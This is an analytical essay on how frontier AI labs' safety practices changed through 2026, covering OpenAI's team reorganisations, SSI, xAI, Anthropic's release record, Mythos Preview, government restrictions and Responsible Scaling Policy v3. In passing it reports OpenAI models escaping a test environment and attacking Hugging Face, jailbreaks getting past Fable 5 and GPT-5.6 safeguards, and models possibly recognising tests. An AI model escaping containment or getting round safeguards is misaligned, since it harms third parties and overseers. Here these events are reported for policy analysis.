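OpenAI reorganised its safety work at least twice in 2026, and a third change is in dispute. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that the company had reassigned the team's seven members. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission internally. A spokesperson called the change routine for a fast-moving business. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

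In July OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relies on *Wired*'s reporting, the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the aim was to involve safety work earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

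Then in August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report without asking the company for comment and later added the denial. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says these research leaders all report to Jain. The accounts differ on whether that is still a Preparedness team. Constantin worried that no single team now considers all the risks together, only weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

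Merging safety work with research could strengthen the safety work or weaken it. Safety staff who join a project early can change a model while changes are still easy, but they may find it harder to object when their manager is responsible for finishing that model. A record of releases that safety staff had delayed would help show which is happening, but an organisation chart cannot. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and called the culture "broken". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and learning from what went wrong, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". His view deserves weight because he had three and a half years of direct experience, but his complaint was about OpenAI's whole method and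 would have applied under the old structure too.

### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to sell nothing

Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company said its one goal and only product was a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that it would release nothing else first. The founders argued that this would shield their work from short-term commercial pressure. But they planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stayed ahead.

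SSI depends on investors' money. According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, it raised $1 billion and then $2 billion, which took its valuation to $32 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested $5 billion and agreed to supply its new Vera Rubin computing platform, a deal that SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) also covered. These sums come to $8 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion.

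Sutskever has become less sure of the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw the appeal of staying out of what he called the rat race, where companies face hard trade-offs. But he said that SSI might change course if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that he now thought it more important for people to see powerful AI at work before it became much stronger. He argued that engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and that AI developers may also need failures to learn from. He added that SSI would release its superintelligence gradually even under the original plan.

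This is close to the practice that Robinson condemned at OpenAI. The disagreement is over how bad the first serious failure would be. Learning from mistakes works if the early ones are small and their causes are visible, but not if a model behaves well in use until it is powerful enough to do great damage. A lab that tests only in private avoids exposing the public to its early mistakes but misses the problems that only millions of users would find.

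By August 2026, SSI seemed close to launching its first language model. Globes' Hebrew article *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected the model by the end of that month. It also said that some investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The evidence for that pressure is thin, and Sutskever's change of mind could explain a release equally well. SSI then had just over 50 employees and still no product on sale.

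SSI has so far avoided competing for customers, but it still competes with other labs for staff, chips and funding. Meta hired Gross, then SSI's chief executive, in 2025 after trying to buy the company. Having no customers does leave SSI more computing power for research. Sutskever told Patel that larger labs use much of theirs to serve users, so the gap in research is smaller than their budgets suggest. However, a lab without sales can keep up with rivals' growing budgets only by raising more money from investors, who expect a return at some point. If SSI is the first to succeed, it will have to decide how quickly to release its system while other labs are close behind. The plan therefore postpones commercial competition, but it could make the final stage harder, because SSI would face its first major release decision without experience of releasing less dangerous systems.

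Xataka describes SSI's work as almost completely secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has been careful in the meantime. Giving up revenue for two years is evidence that the founders meant what they said about products, but it doesn't show how they test their models.

### xAI and the theory of the curious machine

Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He incorporated xAI in Nevada the same month. In April he made an unusual safety argument to Fox News: an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. When he presented the company in July, he again said that a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, became an adviser to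 xAI.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised two objections that month. First, developers do not know how to give an AI any chosen goal reliably, and curiosity is no easier to instil than kindness. Second, an AI that valued people only for being interesting might still harm them, as biologists harm mice they find interesting. It might keep only a few people, or change them into something more interesting.

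xAI's later conduct gives little sign of special caution. It began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a company with a stated public purpose, but gave up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported more than a year later. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update. It released a new model, Grok 4, the next day without the safety report that other leading labs usually publish. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, though he admitted that his own company's practices had problems too. Around the start of 2026 users got Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images, and regulators in several countries opened investigations before xAI restricted the feature.

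The *Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Former employees told *The Verge* the same month that safety was a "dead org" there, and one said that Musk equated safety with censorship. Musk answered that safety was everyone's job at xAI and needed no separate department. That can work in a mature industry, where detailed standards tell every engineer what to check, but it is less convincing for a new technology, where somebody first has to design the checks.

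Some evidence points the other way. xAI signed voluntary safety commitments at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in August 2025, after missing its own deadline, it published a safety framework and a report on Grok 4. These steps moved xAI slightly closer to its more careful rivals, although the summit and public criticism probably influenced it as much as any rival's example did. Musk also supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models, which OpenAI opposed. The bill would have imposed duties on his own company, so his fear of AI may well be sincere.

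xAI's founding claim that safety comes from seeking the truth shaped Grok by giving the company a reason to remove restrictions on what the model could discuss. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, and it deleted that instruction after Grok's antisemitic posts. There is no sign that the founding claim ever led to more testing or slower releases. xAI is therefore weak evidence that competition makes careful labs less careful, because it may never have been careful in the sense that Anthropic's founders meant.

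### Money, customers and enforcement

| | Outside capital | Product sales | Who can enforce the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very dependent, first on Microsoft and later on many investors | About $40 billion a year in August 2026 | The foundation's board, watched by two attorneys general |
| SSI | Completely dependent, with Nvidia the largest known investor | None as of August 2026 | No outside body that the company has announced |
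| xAI | Very dependent; part of Musk's SpaceX since February 2026 | Grok subscriptions and access for businesses | In practice, Musk |

The OpenAI sales figure comes from unnamed people cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

Safe Superintelligence, which has no sales, has kept closest to its founding plan, as sceptics would expect. But it is also the youngest of the three labs, and its founder was considering a change of plan before it had earned anything. Dependence on capital explains a good deal at OpenAI, where each change of structure followed a need to raise more money. It explains less at xAI, where the safety team was two or three people. Investors did not force Musk to keep it that small, because he controlled the company and was already rich enough to pay for a team of 50 himself.

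OpenAI is the only one of the three where people with formal power over the company tried to overrule its chief executive. The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, which it had a clear right to do. Microsoft had no vote, but as Semafor recounts, it defeated the board by threatening to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of the staff said they might go. The directors could have kept control of the nonprofit, but most of what made OpenAI valuable would have moved to Microsoft. A board that wants to enforce a mission against its chief executive therefore needs the support of enough employees, and enough money to carry on without the investors who side with him.

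## Public releases: how often and how soon Anthropic ships new models

In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, Amodei decided not to release the company's chatbot, which was more powerful than anything he had seen before. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, reports that many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. On a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, Amodei said he had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the delay lasted about six months and that Anthropic had also been unsure whether the model was safe. He told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

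The race began anyway, and Anthropic's work on Claude helped to start it. According to a Reuters report that Inside Retail republished in June 2026, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, but in mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. An older account, Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, also traces the rush to a fear that rivals would launch first, but adds that OpenAI's executives wanted feedback to improve their next model. If Reuters's anonymous sources are right, Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by three months or more just by building Claude. Releasing Claude in summer 2022 would probably have provoked OpenAI even sooner, so holding it back may still have gained some time.

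Sceptics can also point out that the sacrifice looks larger in hindsight. At the time, nobody had shown that a chatbot could become the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and a company of 50 people might have struggled to run one. Anthropic published its explanation in March 2023, when it had already begun to deploy Claude and had a reason to present the delay well. Even so, Anthropic held its chatbot back for months, while OpenAI hurried out the similar one it was developing at the first rumour of competition. Anthropic was also slower to open Claude to everyone. It limited the first version to approved users, Vox reported, and opened Claude 2 to the general public only in July 2023.

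### The disputed promise about the frontier

Some people believed that Anthropic had gone further and promised never to push the frontier with a release. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from Amodei that the company was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier when it launched a model. The writer Gwern Branwen described a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that left him with a similar understanding. He thought Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but sell access only to second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first.

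Others recall a less strict position. One researcher who later joined Anthropic recalled that its strategy was to think carefully about when to release models, and that it had no rule against advancing the state of the art. Some employees have since said that staying behind the state of the art was a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

Anthropic's published strategy contains no such rule. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but that statement concerns publishing research, not selling models. Anthropic also promised to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and said it must make every effort to keep its safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. But its argument for working at the frontier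 favored less restraint, so a reader could find support for either understanding in the essay.

Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 made the disagreement public. Anthropic advertised the model as better than its peers on most common tests, and Perrigo described it as by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Critics argued that either the advertising was misleading or Anthropic had done something it had led people to believe it wouldn't do. Defenders replied that a small improvement on GPT-4 was not a meaningful advance, and that critics were treating a stated preference as a promise.

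The two private accounts agree closely, and they fit the first two generations of Claude, which were both weaker than GPT-4. So Amodei probably described something like a second-best policy in 2022. Other people's memories of a conversation can't establish whether he meant it as binding. But an early investor had reason to feel misled, and critics complained that Anthropic never clearly announced a change of plan.

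The change is an example of downward convergence. Anthropic went from holding back a strong model to releasing and advertising one that beat its rivals' best, as OpenAI already did. Three months later it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which TIME called its "latest broadside" in the race. ChatGPT had already started that race, so Anthropic could no longer prevent one by holding models back. This makes the change easier to defend, but it also means the original restraint depended on what competitors did.

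Bloomberg Businessweek reports that in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make bioweapons. It came out on 24 February, so any extra work after the warning took days, compared with the months Anthropic had waited in 2022.

### Records and release dates

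Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

Anthropic led the index early on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its last model to do so in 2024, and OpenAI's o1 later held first place for a little over three months. The table below uses Epoch's scores and dates to show how many releases beat every earlier model from any company. Models that one company released on the same day count as one release. The table also shows the average time each company took to beat its own previous best.

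| | Overall records, April–December 2025 | Overall records, January–June 2026 | Days between own best models, 2025 | Days between own best models, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 68 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 3 | 80 | 49 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 154 | 93 |

The 2025 averages start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February for Anthropic, o3 in April for OpenAI and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google. Each of Google's figures is based on a single interval. OpenAI's 2026 figure includes GPT-5.6, which the company described as its most capable model yet, with the model's release dated to its limited preview on 26 June. Using its public launch in July instead would raise the average to about 53 days.

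Intervals between releases were longer in 2024. Anthropic took about three and a half months to go from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another eight to reach Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI took about seven months between GPT-4o in May and the full version of o1 in December. Both companies also upgraded models that year without renaming them, so customers didn't have to wait that long for improvements.

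Anthropic's zeros are better explained by rivals getting ahead of it, sometimes narrowly, than by a policy of selling only second-best models. Reuters reported that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success with them. A company that wanted to stay second would have had no need to hurry. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.55 in February 2026, higher than any earlier model, and missed the record only because OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, scored 155.85.

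Claude Fable 5 came even closer in June. ProPakistani reported that Epoch first ranked it top, with 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, but Epoch's later scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch's uncertainty range for each model is more than 11 points wide, so the order means very little.

Coincidence could reasonably explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 5 February 2026, so the shared date doesn't prove that they time their launches against each other. If each releases a major model about every 49 days, or 35 working days, any one Anthropic launch has about a 3% chance of falling on the same working day as an OpenAI launch. Anthropic made four such launches between February and June, which gives about an 11% chance of at least one match. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of the benchmarking company Arena, has better grounds for seeing a link because he follows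 many releases. He told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases a model, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa.

Amodei said in a February interview reported by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing what he thought was more safety work than other companies did. That work has not made Anthropic slower than OpenAI to release new models. Anthropic already released them more often in 2025, and both companies have sped up since, so it did not simply give up a slower schedule to match its rival. Each company could be responding to the other, and better tools for writing code and running experiments would shorten the time between releases at both.

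### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company decided not to release it to the public. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing. The partners could find and repair weaknesses in their software before other developers built models with the same abilities.

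OpenAI faced a similar choice 16 days later but released a version of its model, GPT-5.5, to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous uses. GPT-5.5 was roughly as capable in a cyberattack as Mythos Preview, if slightly worse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

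Two companies therefore had models of similar ability in the same month, and only Anthropic kept its model from the public, though no law or government order required it to. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview is the best evidence in the release record that Anthropic still behaves differently from its rivals, because it probably cost Anthropic sales and its main rival declined to do the same.

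There are reasons not to read too much into Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced it, no competitor sold anything comparable, so waiting risked relatively little business. Offering a dangerous model only to chosen partners is also good publicity for the company. And Anthropic kept selling other new models, releasing Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May. But it kept Mythos Preview restricted for nearly seven weeks after GPT-5.5 appeared, when customers could get similar abilities elsewhere and waiting risked more business.

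Defenders seem to have used the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly number before Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners had already been finding and fixing bugs with the model. But GPT-5.5 was on sale by then, and its users could have found some of these vulnerabilities, so Anthropic cannot take credit for the whole increase.

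On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against cyberattacks, and continued to offer trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version without those safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepted that the cautious roll-out was justified, but noted that people can get round such safeguards. Anthropic was now selling a powerful model to everyone while blocking its most dangerous uses, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.5. The remaining difference was that Anthropic had given only defenders access to its earlier model for two months.

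### The government restrictions of June and July 2026

The US government imposed the next restrictions on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

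Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said the jailbreak gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a restricted group on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new system to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

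On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to stagger the release. Officials approved each customer's access during this preview, according to The Next Web (2026), which described the arrangement as going beyond the voluntary reviews that President Trump had established by executive order on 2 June. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

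The same government imposed these restrictions on both companies' newest models within two weeks because it was worried about the same kind of attack. Neither company was copying the other, and both complained. OpenAI said this sort of government access process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic, despite its earlier caution, argued for shared standards that the government would apply consistently to every developer.

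Anthropic may have influenced the policy indirectly. It publicly described Mythos Preview's capabilities in April, eight weeks before the executive order. If that announcement persuaded officials to act, Anthropic's example affected OpenAI through the government, but the dates alone cannot establish this. The June restrictions also make later limited releases harder to interpret. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic reportedly recorded the company's agreement to work with the government on future releases, so a slow roll-out may now reflect what officials want as much as the company's own caution.

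### Testing time and system cards

How long a lab tests a model before release would measure its caution more directly than how often it releases one, but release dates do not show how long testing took. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 12 days after Opus 4.8, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex. Both companies must therefore work on several models at once, so a short gap between launches does not mean a short test.

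OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model and strengthening its defences, which is too vague to compare with another lab's work. Time spent is also a poor guide to results. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that AISI found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber abilities within hours in tests before the public launch. OpenAI says it then fixed them. Fable 5's safeguards failed soon after release, so neither company's safeguards held up well against determined outsiders.

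Labs differ more visibly in when they publish a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic published a 244-page card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced that it would not release the model to the public. In July, xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 without the transparency report required by SB 53, a California law, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project. The group argued that the company may have broken the law. xAI had made a similar omission with Grok 4 a year earlier, before the law was in force. Because the law now requires a report, a developer that publishes one on time may only be complying with it.

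## Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Anthropic decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview after building it and seeing what it could do. With a safety framework, a lab tries to settle such questions before a finished product and waiting customers make caution harder. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the first of its kind from any AI company. Its best-known part was a promise to pause training or release if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

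### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of safeguards. ASL-3, for example, came to cover models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Before selling such a model, Anthropic had to add classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. It also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards.

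Anthropic had to test its models often enough to notice when they were approaching a dangerous level of capability. At first it repeated its main tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. The wording was firmer in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

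After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses, which it still lists on its page of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area did not establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the danger minimal and deserves credit for publishing the list. But in October 2024 it also relaxed the rules it had broken, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates. It argued, plausibly, that rushing the tests made them worse.

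Anthropic made a similar change in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that people seeking a weapon were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal its weights, and that few employees could manage such a theft. That may be right, but the company changed the standard just before it had to meet it.

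The policy did change what Anthropic built. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led its 2026 rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei, credits the policy with making Claude much harder to misuse for biological weapons. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared target. Karnofsky has an interest in the policy's reputation, but he says he is unsure whether the result justified the effort. The classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate customers, so Anthropic was accepting a commercial cost.

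### How the idea spread

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies followed the same basic design of defining dangerous capabilities, testing for them and matching them with safeguards. OpenAI said it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level too early, it would put deployment or development on hold or take other protective steps.

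Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on the frameworks. This is the best evidence for upward convergence, since Anthropic moved first and its rivals took on written duties they had not had before. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz harshly criticizes Anthropic's later conduct but still lists the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks among the successes of Anthropic's policy.

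Labs also had reasons besides Anthropic's example to publish safety frameworks. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of frontier models, worked with Karnofsky in 2023 to develop and promote the idea, so labs could have taken it from METR as well as from Anthropic. The British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Imitation is therefore a better explanation for the OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents, which came before Seoul, than for those that followed. Anthropic may still have influenced the later documents, because it was the first to publish the kind of framework that governments asked for at Seoul.

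The new laws do not necessarily hold Anthropic to the RSP itself, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker alternative like this, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) includes his criticism and the list of costly decisions that Amodei offered in reply.

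### When caution began to depend on competitors

All three companies eventually wrote that their safeguards might depend on what their rivals did. The wording of Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 clauses comes from Williams and Freund.

| Date | Company | When rivals' conduct could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
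| October 2024 | Anthropic | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | For safeguards that do little good unless the whole industry adopts them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If another developer had built or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for future models become firm promises only if rivals have them too or Anthropic has a clear lead |

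Anthropic wrote the first escape clause and was the first to widen it. Google DeepMind followed four months after that change, and OpenAI after six. Going by these dates, Anthropic, a spinoff motivated by safety, led its rivals towards adopting safety frameworks and also towards weakening the promises in them.

The dates do not prove that the other labs copied Anthropic. METR had suggested an escape clause when it first described the idea in 2023, and any company that makes an expensive promise has a reason to want a way out. OpenAI's clause is also narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which simple copying would not produce. To use its clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the rival's system existed, admit publicly that it was lowering its requirements, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's clause could apply to a rival that was only "on track to imminently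 pass" a threshold, although Anthropic promised in return to press the American government for regulation.

Google DeepMind may also have influenced Anthropic. In February 2025, it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on other companies. A year later, Anthropic reorganised its entire policy around the same distinction between its own commitments and its recommendations for the industry.

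### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the "public commitment" sentence and with it the company's implied promise to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. The policy no longer specified safeguards two levels ahead. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, which had never been a formal category. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because the model could attack software. No threshold in the policy required this, so the company's most expensive act of caution that spring came from its managers' judgement.

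Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include security at roughly RAND Security Level 4, a standard that would protect a model's weights from theft by states. Under its old policy, Anthropic expected to meet the equivalent standard by itself.

Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. If a model could plausibly sabotage the systems that people rely on to keep AI safe, the company will publish what it knows about the model's abilities and how it monitors them. If a model can automate AI research, the company will carry out ambitious security projects, log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble. These promises for future models mostly describe work that Anthropic will do, whereas the old ones set a level of safety it had to reach before continuing.

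Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors near this level have contained the risk, it will also delay to do the same. If only one competitor has a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it at similar cost, but will not necessarily delay development.

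Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from a model that can automate AI research, and that one rival has excellent safeguards and the other has poor ones. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and one of its rivals is unsafe. Sceptics worry about this situation, a close race with at least one careless competitor.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will add to them if rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which it admits will be often. Uncertainty was a reason to keep a safeguard under the old policy, but now it can be a reason not to add one. The result resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader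 is safer the larger its lead.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a commitment to disclose more information. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must estimate the total danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, it must compare itself with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. In that case, the report also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. In other cases, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

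Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case for safety into separate claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the company could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. Outsiders can challenge each claim separately, which is much harder with a general assurance. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low. However, Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one.

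The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, because he thinks unachievable ones can distort a company's priorities and its assessment of risk. One goal was to develop an internal method that could match all the outside participants in Anthropic's bounty programme at finding jailbreaks of the biological and chemical weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so the early finish may mean that the work went well or that the target was easy.

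### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic's case rests on a collective-action problem, in which every company might benefit from a shared rule but each would lose by following it alone. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger from AI depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.
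4. The world could end up less safe, so a developer should not promise in advance to pause alone.

Few critics deny that the danger depends on every developer, but one developer's share of it can still be large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the risk comes from the more capable firm. No model on the market equaled Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, so Anthropic's decisions probably mattered more than anyone else's then.

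Whether careless rivals would set the pace depends on how long the pause lasts. Karnofsky argues that reaching the security that the old policy implied for the next levels could have required a pause of years, and that nobody can yet achieve RAND's highest security level. A lab that stopped for years would lose its lead. But if computing power for training grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier calculation, a six-week pause would leave a lab with about 83% of its rival's computing power. The argument is therefore strong against an open-ended promise to pause but much weaker against a limited one. For example, Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to two months while it told governments what was wrong.

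The claim about lost influence also needs care, because it would justify almost anything that kept Anthropic near the front. One critic in an online discussion of the change objected that a company's caution is not permanent. A developer that keeps up with a reckless rival by moving just as fast is no longer the cautious one, so the world gains less if it stays in the race. Anthropic could answer that it does more safety research than rivals moving at the same speed, but its case would then depend on that research.

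Williams and Freund think a pause could also have increased Anthropic's influence by giving others a credible sign of danger that might have led them to act. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the present political climate. He says a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money, and that whoever is ahead is in the best position to propose a truce. No frontier lab had paused long enough to test either prediction.

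Even if pausing alone would usually be a mistake, Anthropic had to decide what to do about its existing promise. It said in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Karnofsky wanted to change the policy early because it gave staff a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund, who had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, agree that an open change was better than a promise it would not keep. But they argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for regulation. They also suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals. The collective-action argument does not rule that out, since such a promise would not require Anthropic to stop.

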